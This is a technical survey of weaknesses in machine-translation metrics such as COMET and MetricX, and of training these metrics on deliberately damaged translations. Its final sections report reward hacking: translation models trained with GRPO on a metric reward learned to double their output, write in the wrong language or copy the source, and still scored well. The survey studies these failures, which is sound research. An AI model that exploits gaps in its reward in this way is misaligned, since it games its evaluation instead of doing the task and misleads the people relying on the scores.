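A system can also make the opposite mistake and produce text when there is nothing to translate. The 2024 challenge set simulated this by pairing real German text with an empty source and an empty reference. BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 gave every item 0. COMET's scores varied and tended to be higher for punctuation than for whole sentences. MetricX-24 scored some punctuation marks, words and phrases higher than any news translation that a system submitted to WMT24.

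In 2025, mr7.2.1 gave all 40 Chinese items its lowest score, the most sensible result among the new metrics. UvA-MT and Polycand-2 (a version of COMET that also takes two other translations of the source as input) scored longer invented texts higher than short ones, and gave some of them scores near the middle of the range for genuine translations. Neither metric uses a reference, but both were given the empty source.

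For UvA-MT, a plausible explanation is that each word of a long text helps a language model predict the next, so the average probability rises with length whether or not there is a source. UvA-MT also scored the repetitive, almost entirely unreadable output of a barely trained translation system about as highly as that of the good systems submitted to WMT25. This resembles BARTScore's preference for repeated text.

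Knowles and colleagues suggest that such results may indicate a more general weakness in detecting text that the source does not support, but say this needs further study. The test used ten items of each length and an input that rarely occurs, so it cannot establish how a metric reacts to a translation with one invented sentence.

### Fluent text in the wrong language

Wrong-language output is a more realistic problem, because systems that translate into many languages sometimes choose the wrong one. Zouhar and colleagues took English texts that Online-A, a WMT23 system, had translated into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. They used COMET to score the translations in one language against references in another.

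| Hypothesis | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation in Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

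A system that wrote Russian instead of Ukrainian would lose only 0.025 in COMET score. Zouhar and colleagues also used this version of COMET to score the WMT19 English-to-German systems, where the first and ninth systems were 0.026 apart. The test sets differ, but the comparison suggests that a system that conveys the right meaning in a neighbouring language could outrank weaker systems that use the correct language.

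When the task was to translate into Russian, even Chinese output scored higher than an unrelated Russian sentence, although both are useless to a reader who knows only Russian. COMET's encoder represents all languages in a shared space, where sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together.

If a QE metric's input does not name the target language, good German and Spanish translations of an English sentence are equally correct. Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of the experiment for this reason.

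In 2024, Knowles and colleagues tested QE metrics on ten English texts to be translated into German. For each text, they scored a second human translation in German, a Spanish translation, and the Spanish translation with parts replaced by German. The table shows how often each metric scored the first text at least as highly as the second.

| Metric | German against Spanish | Mixture against Spanish |
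|---|---|---|
| chrF | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| COMET | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| MetricX-24 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| xCOMET | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MetricX-24, QE | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| xCOMET, QE | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CometKiwi | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

CometKiwi ranked the Spanish translation first for six of the ten texts, which is clearly an error. A German reference prevented this error in COMET and xCOMET.

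Preferring Spanish to the mixture is less clearly wrong, because the mixture reads oddly even though it contains some of the requested language. Knowles and colleagues later called the mixture's proper score an open question. GEMBA-ESA's full marks did not carry over to Japanese-to-Chinese translation, where it scored English text above a mixture of Chinese, English and Japanese in all five cases.

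In 2025, the team compared metric scores for English text and for a mixture of English and Chinese, using 18 Japanese segments that were meant to be translated into Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English text higher in 16 cases, although its input format names the target language. CometKiwi and UvA-MT each did so in 17. By contrast, mr7.2.1 scored the mixture higher in all 18 cases, and Polycand-2 did so in 17, perhaps because the other translations in its input show which language the user wants.

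Zouhar and colleagues propose running a language identifier first and setting the score of wrong-language output to 0. This should work well when the output is in Chinese instead of Russian. Knowles and colleagues point out that not every language with little data has a good identifier, and translation systems are also more likely to go wrong in these languages. The lack of a good identifier is a more serious problem when the metric is used as a training reward, because a system can then learn to write in the wrong language.

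### Rewording and irrelevant labels

Human and machine translations often have a style called translationese, with wording that stays close to the source. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether translationese in the reference affects COMET. They scored English-to-German systems from WMT20 against the usual reference and against a version that people had paraphrased as much as possible. With the paraphrased reference, the best system's score on the 2020 version of COMET fell from 0.578 to 0.371, but only two adjacent systems swapped ranks. COMET agreed with human raters on the order of 92.4 per cent of system pairs with either reference.

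With the WMT19 systems and the 2022 version of COMET, this agreement fell slightly, from 87.5 to 84.5 per cent. Rewording the reference therefore changes the absolute score a lot but the ranking very little. This is consistent with the tolerance for machine-translated references that Vamvas and colleagues found.

They also asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the output of the ten best WMT19 systems without showing it the source. COMET kept 41 of the 45 system pairs in their original order, and CometKiwi kept 37. This is weak evidence about translationese, because nobody checked whether paraphrasing changed the quality of the translations. Paraphrasing also narrowed the COMET gap between first and tenth place from 0.031 to 0.013, so small fluctuations were enough to change the order.

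A more artificial experiment tested whether a meaningless label can change a score. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with the year of the WMT campaign written in front of each translation. The average human rating in this training data was 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. They then put the same year in front of every translation in a test set. The retrained metric's average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021".

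So the retrained metric had learned to associate a number with quality. Zouhar and colleagues add that it extrapolates the improvement to later years, but their figures don't show a continuing rise, since "2024" gave only 0.739. They suspect, but did not test, that someone could game an ordinary metric by imitating the style of a highly rated domain.

### Identical text, different software

COMET scores can differ even when the input words are the same. Zouhar and colleagues scored Online-A's WMT23 translations with one trained model in two versions of the COMET software.

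| Direction | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

Researchers still using Python 3.7 automatically get the older version of the software, because Python 3.7 supports nothing newer. If one paper used the older version and another the newer, the second could appear to improve English-to-German translation by 0.041 even if the translations were identical. The score changes in the opposite direction for English to Chinese, so adding a constant would not correct the difference.

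Lowering the numerical precision of the network's weights from 32 bits to 16 barely changed the scores and cut the time for English to German on a graphics processor from 113 seconds to 55. Lowering it to 8 bits on an ordinary processor raised the average English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as the raters fell from 88.5 to 38.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. In the other three directions, that share was between 47.5 and 60.8 per cent. COMET does not offer reduced precision by default, so this affects only people who modify the software.

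Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 50 gave COMET scores without saying which COMET model produced them. They released sacreCOMET, a tool that prints a short signature listing the model, precision and software versions.

Other metrics can vary from one run to the next. Knowles and colleagues entered some translations twice in the WMT24 metrics task, once in their challenge set and once as an ordinary submission. BLEU, chrF and GEMBA-ESA gave the same scores both times, and CometKiwi's scores differed by at most 0.1 per cent of its range. For English to German, scores from the QE version of MetricX-24 differed by up to 7.3 per cent. In a separate test of eight pairs of Spanish words, the higher-scoring of two words for "peanut butter" changed when this metric scored them repeatedly.

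Knowles and colleagues suspect that batch size and hardware cause the score differences. The largest difference, 98.9 per cent of the range, came from a version of Prism that scores several segments together. The challenge set had no document boundaries, so the metric probably received the same segment in a different context. This kind of difference may be intended, but users need to know about it to reproduce a score.

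### The same translation in another script

Salvin and Hingmire examined whether COMET scores for languages with different scripts are comparable. Such comparisons assume what they call script invariance. If π_p is an operation that rewrites a text in script p without changing its words, then a translation h of source s, with reference r, should satisfy

COMET(s, π_p(h), π_p(r)) = COMET(s, h, r)

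They tested this on translations from English into five Indian languages, with 1,400 MQM-rated segments for each. An automatic transliterator rewrote both the translation and the reference in Latin letters. They left the English source unchanged and reused the original human ratings. The scores below come from the 2022 version of COMET, multiplied by 100. Agreement is Spearman's correlation with the ratings, which depends only on how the scores rank the translations.

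| Language | Score, own script | Score, Latin script | Agreement, own script | Agreement, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Raters had found no errors in a Malayalam sentence about the last match of the All Blacks, a rugby team. COMET gave it 94.4 in Malayalam script and 56.2 in Latin letters. This loss of 38.2 points is an extreme case, as the average loss for Malayalam was 14.0 points.

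A stable average can be misleading. For Marathi, the mean score rose by one point, but agreement with the raters fell about as much as it did for Hindi. Scores rose for the worst translations and fell for the best. One translation with a human rating of 0 out of 25 went from 36.6 to 62.7. Salvin and Hingmire suggest that the Latin spelling drops marks that distinguish Marathi words, which makes a bad translation look more like the reference.

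### How the tokeniser contributes

Before COMET's encoder processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 250,000 entries. Common words can stay whole, while unfamiliar strings break into short fragments. The Tamil translations needed 1.32 times as many pieces as their English sources when written in Tamil script, and 2.35 times as many in Latin letters. Salvin and Hingmire also used a small language model to estimate how much information each piece carried, and for Tamil this fell by 68 per cent. The encoder therefore has to derive the meaning from more pieces, each carrying less information.

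Latin letters make the results worse, even though the vocabulary comes mostly from text in Latin script, because a Tamil word is an even less familiar string in Latin spelling than in Tamil script. The experiment thus demonstrates a penalty for unfamiliar spelling rather than for scripts other than Latin.

Gujarati had the smallest increase in the number of pieces, 15 per cent, but the largest drop in score, so the number of pieces does not predict the drop by itself. Salvin and Hingmire explain this by combining the number of pieces with the information in each, since Gujarati pieces already carried the least information in their own script. With only five languages, however, it is easy to find a measure that fits.

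The transliterator may have damaged the text, in which case lower scores were appropriate. Salvin and Hingmire reply that bad text would have affected every metric, whereas the agreement of BLEU and chrF with the ratings hardly changed. This does not rule out damage, because the same program rewrote the translation and the reference, and if it made the same mistake in both, they would still overlap. Ratings of the Latin-script text would settle the question, and the team leaves these to future work.

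The study also attributes 22.9 per cent of the variation in the original scores to script, because Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, score lower than the other three languages. But some of that gap may reflect worse translations. Raters put 47 per cent of the Marathi segments and 38 per cent of the Hindi ones in the most severe error class, compared with under 5 per cent for Gujarati and Malayalam. Quality doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since Tamil had 31 per cent of its segments in that class and still averaged 84.9.

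### Correcting the scale but not the ranking

Salvin and Hingmire distinguish two faults. Scores for different languages and scripts lie in different ranges, and COMET ranks translations less accurately within one language and script. Rescaling can repair only the first fault, because a strictly increasing function of the scores doesn't change the order of the translations or Spearman's correlation.

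Their correction for the first fault, COMET-QN, treats each combination of language and script as a group. It replaces a score s_i in a group of n translations with

s_i′ = Q_R(rank(s_i)/(n + 1))

Here rank(s_i) is the score's position in its group, counted from the lowest, R is the pooled set of all scores for text in its own script, and Q_R returns the value at a given position in R. Each group's median therefore becomes the median of R, and every other position is mapped the same way. For example, five scores for Gujarati text in Latin script, 71.07, 76.41, 78.14, 78.24 and 80.33, become 68.21, 77.27, 83.14, 87.58 and 91.48. The order is preserved, but the gap between the third and fourth scores grows from 0.10 to 4.44, so the distances between corrected scores mean little in a small group. Salvin and Hingmire recommend at least a few hundred segments per group.

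Across all ten groups combined, agreement with the raters rose from 0.300 to 0.399. Agreement within each group necessarily stayed the same. The correction needs no human ratings. A WMT25 metric, rankedCOMET, had earlier applied a similar normalisation to each language pair.

The method assumes that translation quality has the same distribution in every group, and Salvin and Hingmire warn that it erases any real difference in quality between groups. Their own data appear to violate the assumption, since COMET-QN would give the Marathi and Gujarati translations the same average score even though Marathi has a far larger share of severe errors. The improvement was also measured on a pool that contains every translation twice, once in each script, so it shows that the method can align the scores of two spellings of the same translations, but not that it makes ordinary Hindi and Malayalam scores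 comparable.

To recover some of the lost ranking accuracy, they trained a second model to predict a translation's score in its own script from its Latin-script score and the tokeniser measurements. They trained it on four languages at a time and tested it on the fifth. It recovered 17.1 per cent of the lost agreement on average, ranging from 38.6 per cent for Gujarati to −20.3 per cent for Marathi, where it made the ranking worse. However, its input includes measurements of the text in the original script, and anyone who has that text can avoid the loss by scoring it directly with COMET.

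xCOMET and CometKiwi use the same vocabulary as COMET and so break up the text in the same way. Salvin and Hingmire did not test whether their scores suffer as much, or whether MetricX, which has a different vocabulary, has the same problem.

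## Training metrics on deliberately damaged translations

Human ratings cover few empty, truncated or irrelevant translations, so metric developers have begun to create them. They damage a normal translation in a known way, give it an appropriate score and add it to the training data. Amrhein and Sennrich did this with wrong names and numbers, but the retrained COMET was only slightly better at choosing among real candidates. Later projects automated this process and included more kinds of damage. It is unclear whether such examples teach a metric to compare texts more carefully or only to recognise the kinds of damage it has seen.

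### Automatic damage and its effect on COMET

Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, presented SMAUG, a program that inserts errors serious enough to mislead a reader. To replace a name, SMAUG finds the names in a sentence, blanks one out at random and has the language model mT5 fill the gap. "John saw a movie with Bob" can become "Mike saw a movie with Bob". Because mT5 sometimes produces the original name or a different spelling of it, the program can discard any result fewer than five character edits away from the original. For the other four kinds of error, SMAUG also changes the sentence and then checks the result.

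| Error | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | mT5 replaces one number | The sentence differs but has as many numbers as before |
| Opposite meaning | A second language model adds or removes a negation | A classifier finds that the new sentence contradicts the old one |
| Added content | mT5 inserts text in up to three places | At least eight words differ |
| Missing content | The program deletes a passage between two punctuation marks | The passage is neither too short nor too long |

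Alves and colleagues used SMAUG to test metrics, not to train one. Their 632 items cover translation from Spanish and Portuguese into English and from English into Portuguese. In each item, the good translation comes from a translation system. The bad one is the reference with a single serious error, so it usually shares more words with the reference than the good one does.

Most of the established metrics scored the bad translation higher more often than not. The learned ones handled negation, added content and missing content, but not names and numbers. Metrics new to WMT in 2022 did much better, and QE metrics outperformed reference-based ones on all five kinds of error. Alves and colleagues attribute this gap to the reference-based metrics' reliance on word overlap. The test is especially hard for such metrics because the damaged references overlap heavily with the originals. That overlap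 could also make damaged references useful for training, since ordinary ratings rarely combine high overlap with a low score.

In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) trained COMET on a mixture in which 40 per cent of the examples came from SMAUG and contained wrong names or numbers. They compared this model with ordinary COMET and with a version that also received each translation's BLEU and chrF scores as input. The figures are Kendall's tau or, for challenge sets, a similar statistic.

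| Test | COMET | COMET with damaged examples | COMET with BLEU and chrF scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM ratings from WMT22 | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| DEMETR | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.912 |
| ACES, mistranslation | 0.186 | 0.255 | 0.148 |
| ACES, added content | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.443 |
| ACES, missing content | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| ACES, untranslated text | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| ACES, wrong language | 0.071 | 0.159 | 0.185 |

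The damaged examples improved detection of added content and wrong-language text, although the training data contained neither kind of damage. This is some evidence that the training generalised to other errors. However, COMET became worse at detecting untranslated text, and its agreement with raters on English-to-German translations fell in all four domains, including from 0.361 to 0.330 in news.

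Whether adding BLEU and chrF scores to a learned metric helps depends on the test. It helps on DEMETR, which compares a machine translation with a copy that has one extra mistake, because the mistake usually reduces the overlap with the reference. In many ACES items, the wrong translation overlaps more with the reference, and there adding the scores made COMET worse at detecting mistranslations.

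### The MetricX-24 recipe

The training data for Google's MetricX-23 included two types of synthetic example: empty translations and copies of the reference. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) extended the list to seven in *MetricX-24*. The labels use the MQM scale, from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

| Type | How the developers made it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | An empty string | 25 |
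| Gibberish | Random words from references in the target language, about as many as in the reference | 25 |
| Fluent but unrelated | The reference of another example, in the same language and of similar length | 25 |
| Undertranslation | A machine translation without one of its sentences or, if it has only one, without the last 20 to 80 per cent of its words | 5 to 25 |
| Duplication | A machine translation followed by itself | 25 |
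| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Copy of the reference | The reference itself | 0 |

The label for undertranslation varies between examples. A translation from Czech that reports new sanctions but omits their effect on the economy is labelled 12.75. A worked example of duplication in the paper is labelled 15 instead of 25, but this did not affect the metric, because the developers left duplicates out of the training data after finding that the metric recognised them anyway.

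Juraska and colleagues sampled 500 rated translations from each of 49 language pairs for most types of synthetic example. For missing punctuation, they sampled 250 for each of 11 punctuation marks. They trained the metric first on DA ratings and then mainly on MQM ratings. Each synthetic type appears once for every 100 rated examples in the first stage and once for every 5,000 in the second. The second stage runs for up to 8,000 steps of 256 examples, so it includes at most about 400 examples of each type.

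The second stage also includes one DA rating for every four MQM ratings. The MQM ratings cover only four language pairs, and training on them alone made the metric worse at others. For English to Czech, the share of pairs of translations that the metric ranked in the same order as the raters fell from 59.5 to 57.4 per cent. Adding the DA ratings raised it to 60.2 per cent.

### One sentence in three forms

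Each hybrid training example contains the source and the candidate translation (the hypothesis), the candidate and the reference, or all three texts. One German source in the training data is "Damit können doppelt so viele Studierende ausgebildet werden wie bisher", and its reference is "In that way, twice as many students can be educated as before." The developers paired this source with an unrelated translation, "She booked a return flight and went home the next day." A second kind of damage is a missing full stop. Under the developers' rule, the damaged translation would be the same reference without its full stop, "In that way, twice as many students can be educated as before".

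| Form of the input | Unrelated translation | Missing full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Source and candidate | source: Damit … bisher. candidate: She booked … day. | source: Damit … bisher. candidate: In that way … before |
| Candidate and reference | candidate: She booked … day. reference: In that way … before. | candidate: In that way … before reference: In that way … before. |
| All three | source: Damit … bisher. candidate: She booked … day. reference: In that way … before. | source: Damit … bisher. candidate: In that way … before reference: In that way … before. |
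| Label | 25 | 1 |

The damage determines the label whatever the form of the input, but the form changes what the metric has to do. With the reference present, the metric could reject the sentence about the flight simply because it shares no words with the reference. Without the reference, it has to compare the English with the German, since the sentence is fluent and of a plausible length. Similarly, the missing full stop is the only difference between the translation and the reference when both are present, but in the QE form only the German indicates that the English needs one.

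### Results for each type of damage

To measure the effect, Juraska and colleagues built test pairs from WMT23 data by the same rules and counted how often the metric scored the undamaged text higher. For copies of the reference, they counted how often it scored the copy above a machine translation. They trained four versions of the hybrid metric, which differ in the data added to the MQM ratings in the second stage. The two versions with no synthetic examples in the second stage had none in the first stage either. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with source and reference as input.

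| Type | MQM only | DA added | Synthetic added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51.4 | 53.6 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Gibberish | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81.0 | 92.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Undertranslation | 68.8 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Duplication | 87.6 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Missing punctuation | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| Copy of the reference | 76.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 | 75.1 |

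Without synthetic examples, the metric did little better than chance at scoring a real translation above an empty one, although training on ordinary ratings was enough for it to reject gibberish. The extra DA ratings alone accounted for more than half of the gain on unrelated translations. The synthetic examples accounted for most of the gain on empty translations and undertranslation.

The same four versions gave these results when the developers withheld the reference:

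| Type | MQM only | DA added | Synthetic added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 69.9 | 66.1 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| Gibberish | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 82.4 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Undertranslation | 81.3 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Duplication | 63.0 | 97.9 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| Missing punctuation | 77.8 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Copy of the reference | 63.0 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 64.1 |

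An accuracy of 99.4 per cent on unrelated translations is more impressive without the reference than with it, because counting shared words is no longer enough. It shows that the metric compares meaning across languages at least roughly, but a rough comparison is enough to tell a sentence about students from one about a flight.

Training on missing punctuation did not help with either input, and without the reference, accuracy fell from 77.8 to 69.3 per cent. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/153, so the test probably had 153 pairs, and the fall amounts to 13 of them. Juraska and colleagues suspect the labels, which give the damaged text an almost perfect score of 1 on the assumption that the reference has no other errors. If the reference is poor, the metric learns to score too generously. They add that source and reference punctuation do not always agree, which makes a missing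 mark harder to detect in QE.

Copies of the reference have the same problem more severely, because their label is always 0. They also reinforce the shortcut that word-for-word agreement with the reference means perfect quality. Juraska and colleagues point out that 100 per cent accuracy would not be desirable, since some machine translations are better than their references.

All these figures measure only whether a metric ranks two texts correctly. A metric passes the undertranslation test even if it deducts just a tenth of a point when half a sentence is missing, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the score is close to its label.

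### Does the metric judge other errors better?

The test examples contain new sentences but the same types of damage as the training examples. They can show that the metric learned to recognise these types, but not that it became better at judging whether a translation has the right meaning. For example, a truncated sentence may sound unfinished, and a metric can learn to penalise that without detecting what is missing.

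Duplication is a small test of transfer, because the developers left it out of training. Training on the other synthetic types raised accuracy on duplicates from 87.6 to 94.4 per cent with the reference and from 63.0 to 84.4 per cent without it, so some of what the metric learned extends to a type of damage it was not trained on. But the DA ratings alone had a larger effect, and a doubled text is about as easy to spot as gibberish.

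The effect on MetricX-23 was much narrower. With a reference, it correctly ranked all the empty translations and 94 per cent of the copies, the two types of damage in its training data. Its accuracy on undertranslation was only 57.8 per cent, and it scored the doubled text above the normal one in 62 per cent of pairs. A lack of synthetic examples cannot be the whole explanation, since MetricX-24 did better on both types even when trained without any. The QE version of MetricX-23, a separate model, correctly ranked 88 per cent of duplicates. Using a reference may have made duplicates harder to detect, because a doubled translation still contains everything that matches the reference.

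The synthetic examples made little difference to agreement with human ratings, which is a broader test. The table shows the share of translation pairs that the hybrid metric, given the reference, ordered as MQM raters did, with credit for ties.

| Direction | MQM only | DA added | Synthetic added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Chinese to English | 54.6 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
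| English to Chinese | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.0 |

The developers trained each version only once, so differences of half a point could be chance. Adding the damaged translations did not visibly lower agreement, which is a good reason to use them. But agreement should have risen if these examples had made the metric much better at checking meaning in general, since ordinary translations also contain errors of meaning. The metric more likely learned to reject gross failures, which are rare in the WMT data.

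By contrast, adding synthetic examples raised the pooled Pearson correlation with English-to-German DA ratings from 0.482 to 0.560 for a version of the metric that always receives the reference. Pearson's r is sensitive to extreme values, so more accurate scores for a few terrible translations could have caused the increase. For English to Czech, the correlation fell from 0.398 to 0.372.

Tests by other researchers found failures close to the ones in the training data. For example, MetricX-24 gave lenient scores to empty translations in the challenge set by Knowles and colleagues, though many of the sources there were single words or punctuation marks, for which an empty translation is closer to a normal one. It also gave high scores to some text paired with an empty source, the reverse of the empty translations it had been trained on. The types of damage in its training data include neither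 this case nor wrong names, which it sometimes missed in the REBEAL test. A system trained to maximise the metric's score can search for such gaps.

### Hybrid training and poor references

A metric trained on the same kind of example with and without a reference may learn how much to rely on each text. Juraska and colleagues hoped it would learn to rely less on poor references. They could test this on WMT23, because its Chinese-to-English references were known to be weak and they had collected new ones. They compared the hybrid with a metric trained only on inputs with both source and reference.

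| References | Trained with references only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Original, weaker | 54.50 | 55.00 |
| Newly collected | 55.78 | 55.82 |

The hybrid was ahead by 0.50 points with the weaker references and by 0.04 with the better ones. Juraska and colleagues say only that this may be evidence that the hybrid relies less on a poor reference. Half a point is not much when each metric was trained only once. The two test sets also differ slightly, since the second includes the original references as the output of an additional "system".

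The hybrid also uses weak references. Its accuracy on the original test set was lower without any reference, at 54.15 per cent, so even the weaker references improved its judgements. In the replacement test by Gain and colleagues, the scores of a smaller version of the same metric changed greatly when the references were unrelated, so it had not learned to disregard a plainly wrong reference.

The hybrid's advantage did not reappear in MetricX-25. On WMT24 data, the hybrid version had slightly lower segment-level agreement than the version trained only with references, for example 57.7 against 58.2 per cent from Japanese to Chinese. Juraska and colleagues submitted the hybrid anyway because some language pairs in the official test had no references.

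### What MetricX-25 changed

MetricX-25 still trains on a small proportion of synthetic examples in both stages, but on inputs without a source only in the first. Because MQM raters work from the source, their scores may not suit an input that contains only the candidate and the reference. The developers found that leaving these inputs out of the second stage did not significantly harm scoring without a source.

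They also replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a newer language model, and removed the upper limit of 25 on the score, because long texts can contain more errors than that limit allows. The synthetic labels still stop at 25, a mismatch that Juraska and colleagues consider small because most synthetic examples are single sentences. However, a long, flawed translation can now get a worse score than the label for an empty one. This may partly explain why MetricX-25 placed empty strings near the middle of its range in the 2025 challenge set, though nobody has tested this. The main results for MetricX-25 concern agreement with human ratings and do not separate the types of damage, so they do not show whether the new language model made the synthetic examples more effective.

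## Reinforcement learning with a translation metric as the reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own output. The model, called the policy, translates a source text, a reward function scores the translation, and an update makes high-scoring translations more probable. The minimum risk training that caused a translation system to write hotel reviews is an early form of RL. Developers now apply newer RL methods to large language models. They often use a learned metric as the reward because it can score millions of translations without a human rater.

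Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take a text and score its quality. Early RL systems for text used word-overlap metrics as rewards and learned to produce disfluent text that scored highly. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem. It became common to validate a new metric against human ratings and then try it as a reward, as happened with BLEURT in 2020 and 2021.

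To show how close the two fields are, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric, on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. On the harder pairs from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 80 per cent. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi was right only 59 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. But such a benchmark, like the WMT tests, uses fixed translations, so it cannot show how a metric scores the unusual text that a policy may produce after training with that metric as its reward.

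### How GRPO amplifies a scoring error

Most of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm published in 2024 in a study of mathematical reasoning. For each source, the policy samples a group of G translations. Translation k gets a reward r_k and an advantage:

A_k = (r_k − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Translation with Thought*).

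The full objective, averaged over the group and over all sources, is

min(ρ_k A_k, clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_k) − β D_KL

The ratio ρ_k is the probability of translation k under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping limits the size of each update. If ε is 0.2, raising a good translation's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain in that update. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

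Suppose seven of eight translations score −3 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and the eighth is a bad translation that the metric overrates at 0. The mean is −2.625 and the standard deviation 0.99, so the bad translation gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. If the bad translation had scored −2.9 instead, its advantage would still be 2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the lead. In minimum risk training, a smaller lead means a smaller push. Under GRPO, a small scoring error can have a large effect if the rest of the group scores about the same. (In practice the other scores vary too, which dilutes a tiny lead.)

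The number of samples also matters. If a metric badly overrates one output in 10,000, an evaluation on 2,000 sentences will probably miss the problem, and a single case would barely change the average. A training run with 254,000 sources and eight samples for each produces about two million outputs, of which the metric would overrate roughly 200. Training on each of these makes similar outputs more probable, so later groups contain more of them.

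### Four bad translations with good scores

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mending the Holes* when they used GRPO to improve translation for languages with few human translations. They had source sentences but no references, so their reward had to come from QE. They used the largest hybrid version of MetricX-24 without a reference.

Models trained on this reward alone produced several kinds of bad output. Liu and colleagues illustrate four of them with an English sentence saying that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee share the goal of making sport safe for athletes. The model was supposed to translate it into Chinese. xCOMET scores are multiplied by 100, and MetricX scores are negated, so 0 is the best score and −25 the worst.

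| Failure | Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated reference | A Chinese translation, a label meaning "Chinese translation:" and the same translation again | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| Wrong language | A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| Non-translation | An English paraphrase of the source | −99.19 (as printed) | −3.08 |
| Over-translation | A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training and competition | 81.06 | −2.05 |

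The xCOMET score of −99.19 is almost certainly a misprint for 99.19, since the scale runs from 0 to 100. If so, the paraphrase, which contains no Chinese, has the highest xCOMET score of the four. The MetricX scores correspond to two or three minor errors under MQM.

The same problem appears in other language pairs. When the task was to translate a French sentence into German, an Italian translation and a French paraphrase received almost perfect scores of −0.35 and −0.37. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, while a Chinese translation with invented details scored −3.70.

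Liu and colleagues do not give the score of a good translation in any of these examples. The examples therefore show that MetricX barely penalises some serious failures, but not that it ranks them above good translations. The results of training on MetricX alone are better evidence that it does.

### Does the metric read the second copy as a reference?

Liu and colleagues call the doubled translation a self-generated reference because, in their view, a hybrid metric treats the second copy as a perfectly matching reference and so gives the translation a high score.

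The example shows only that the score is high. Testing the explanation would require comparing the scores for the translation alone, the translation written twice, and the translation followed by some other text. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. MetricX's input format marks a real reference with "reference:", which does not appear in this output.

Juraska and colleagues, who developed MetricX-24, also report results that count against the explanation. When they withheld the reference, their hybrid metric scored a normal translation above the same translation written twice in 98 per cent of pairs. Their doubled texts had no label between the copies, so the words "Chinese translation:" may explain the different result.

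There is better evidence that the doubled form was rewarded, whatever the reason. The failure occurred in preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, and after training on MetricX alone it appeared in 100 per cent of the outputs. It is unlikely to have become that common unless it scored better than what the model would otherwise have written. Those alternatives were probably poor, since even the translation in the example gets the names of both organisations wrong. Liu and colleagues did not see this failure in models with eight billion parameters.

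### The drift towards copying the source

In some translation directions, the trained model repeated the source sentence instead of translating it. Liu and colleagues report that QE gives such a copy a perfect score, but they do not say how often the copying happened.

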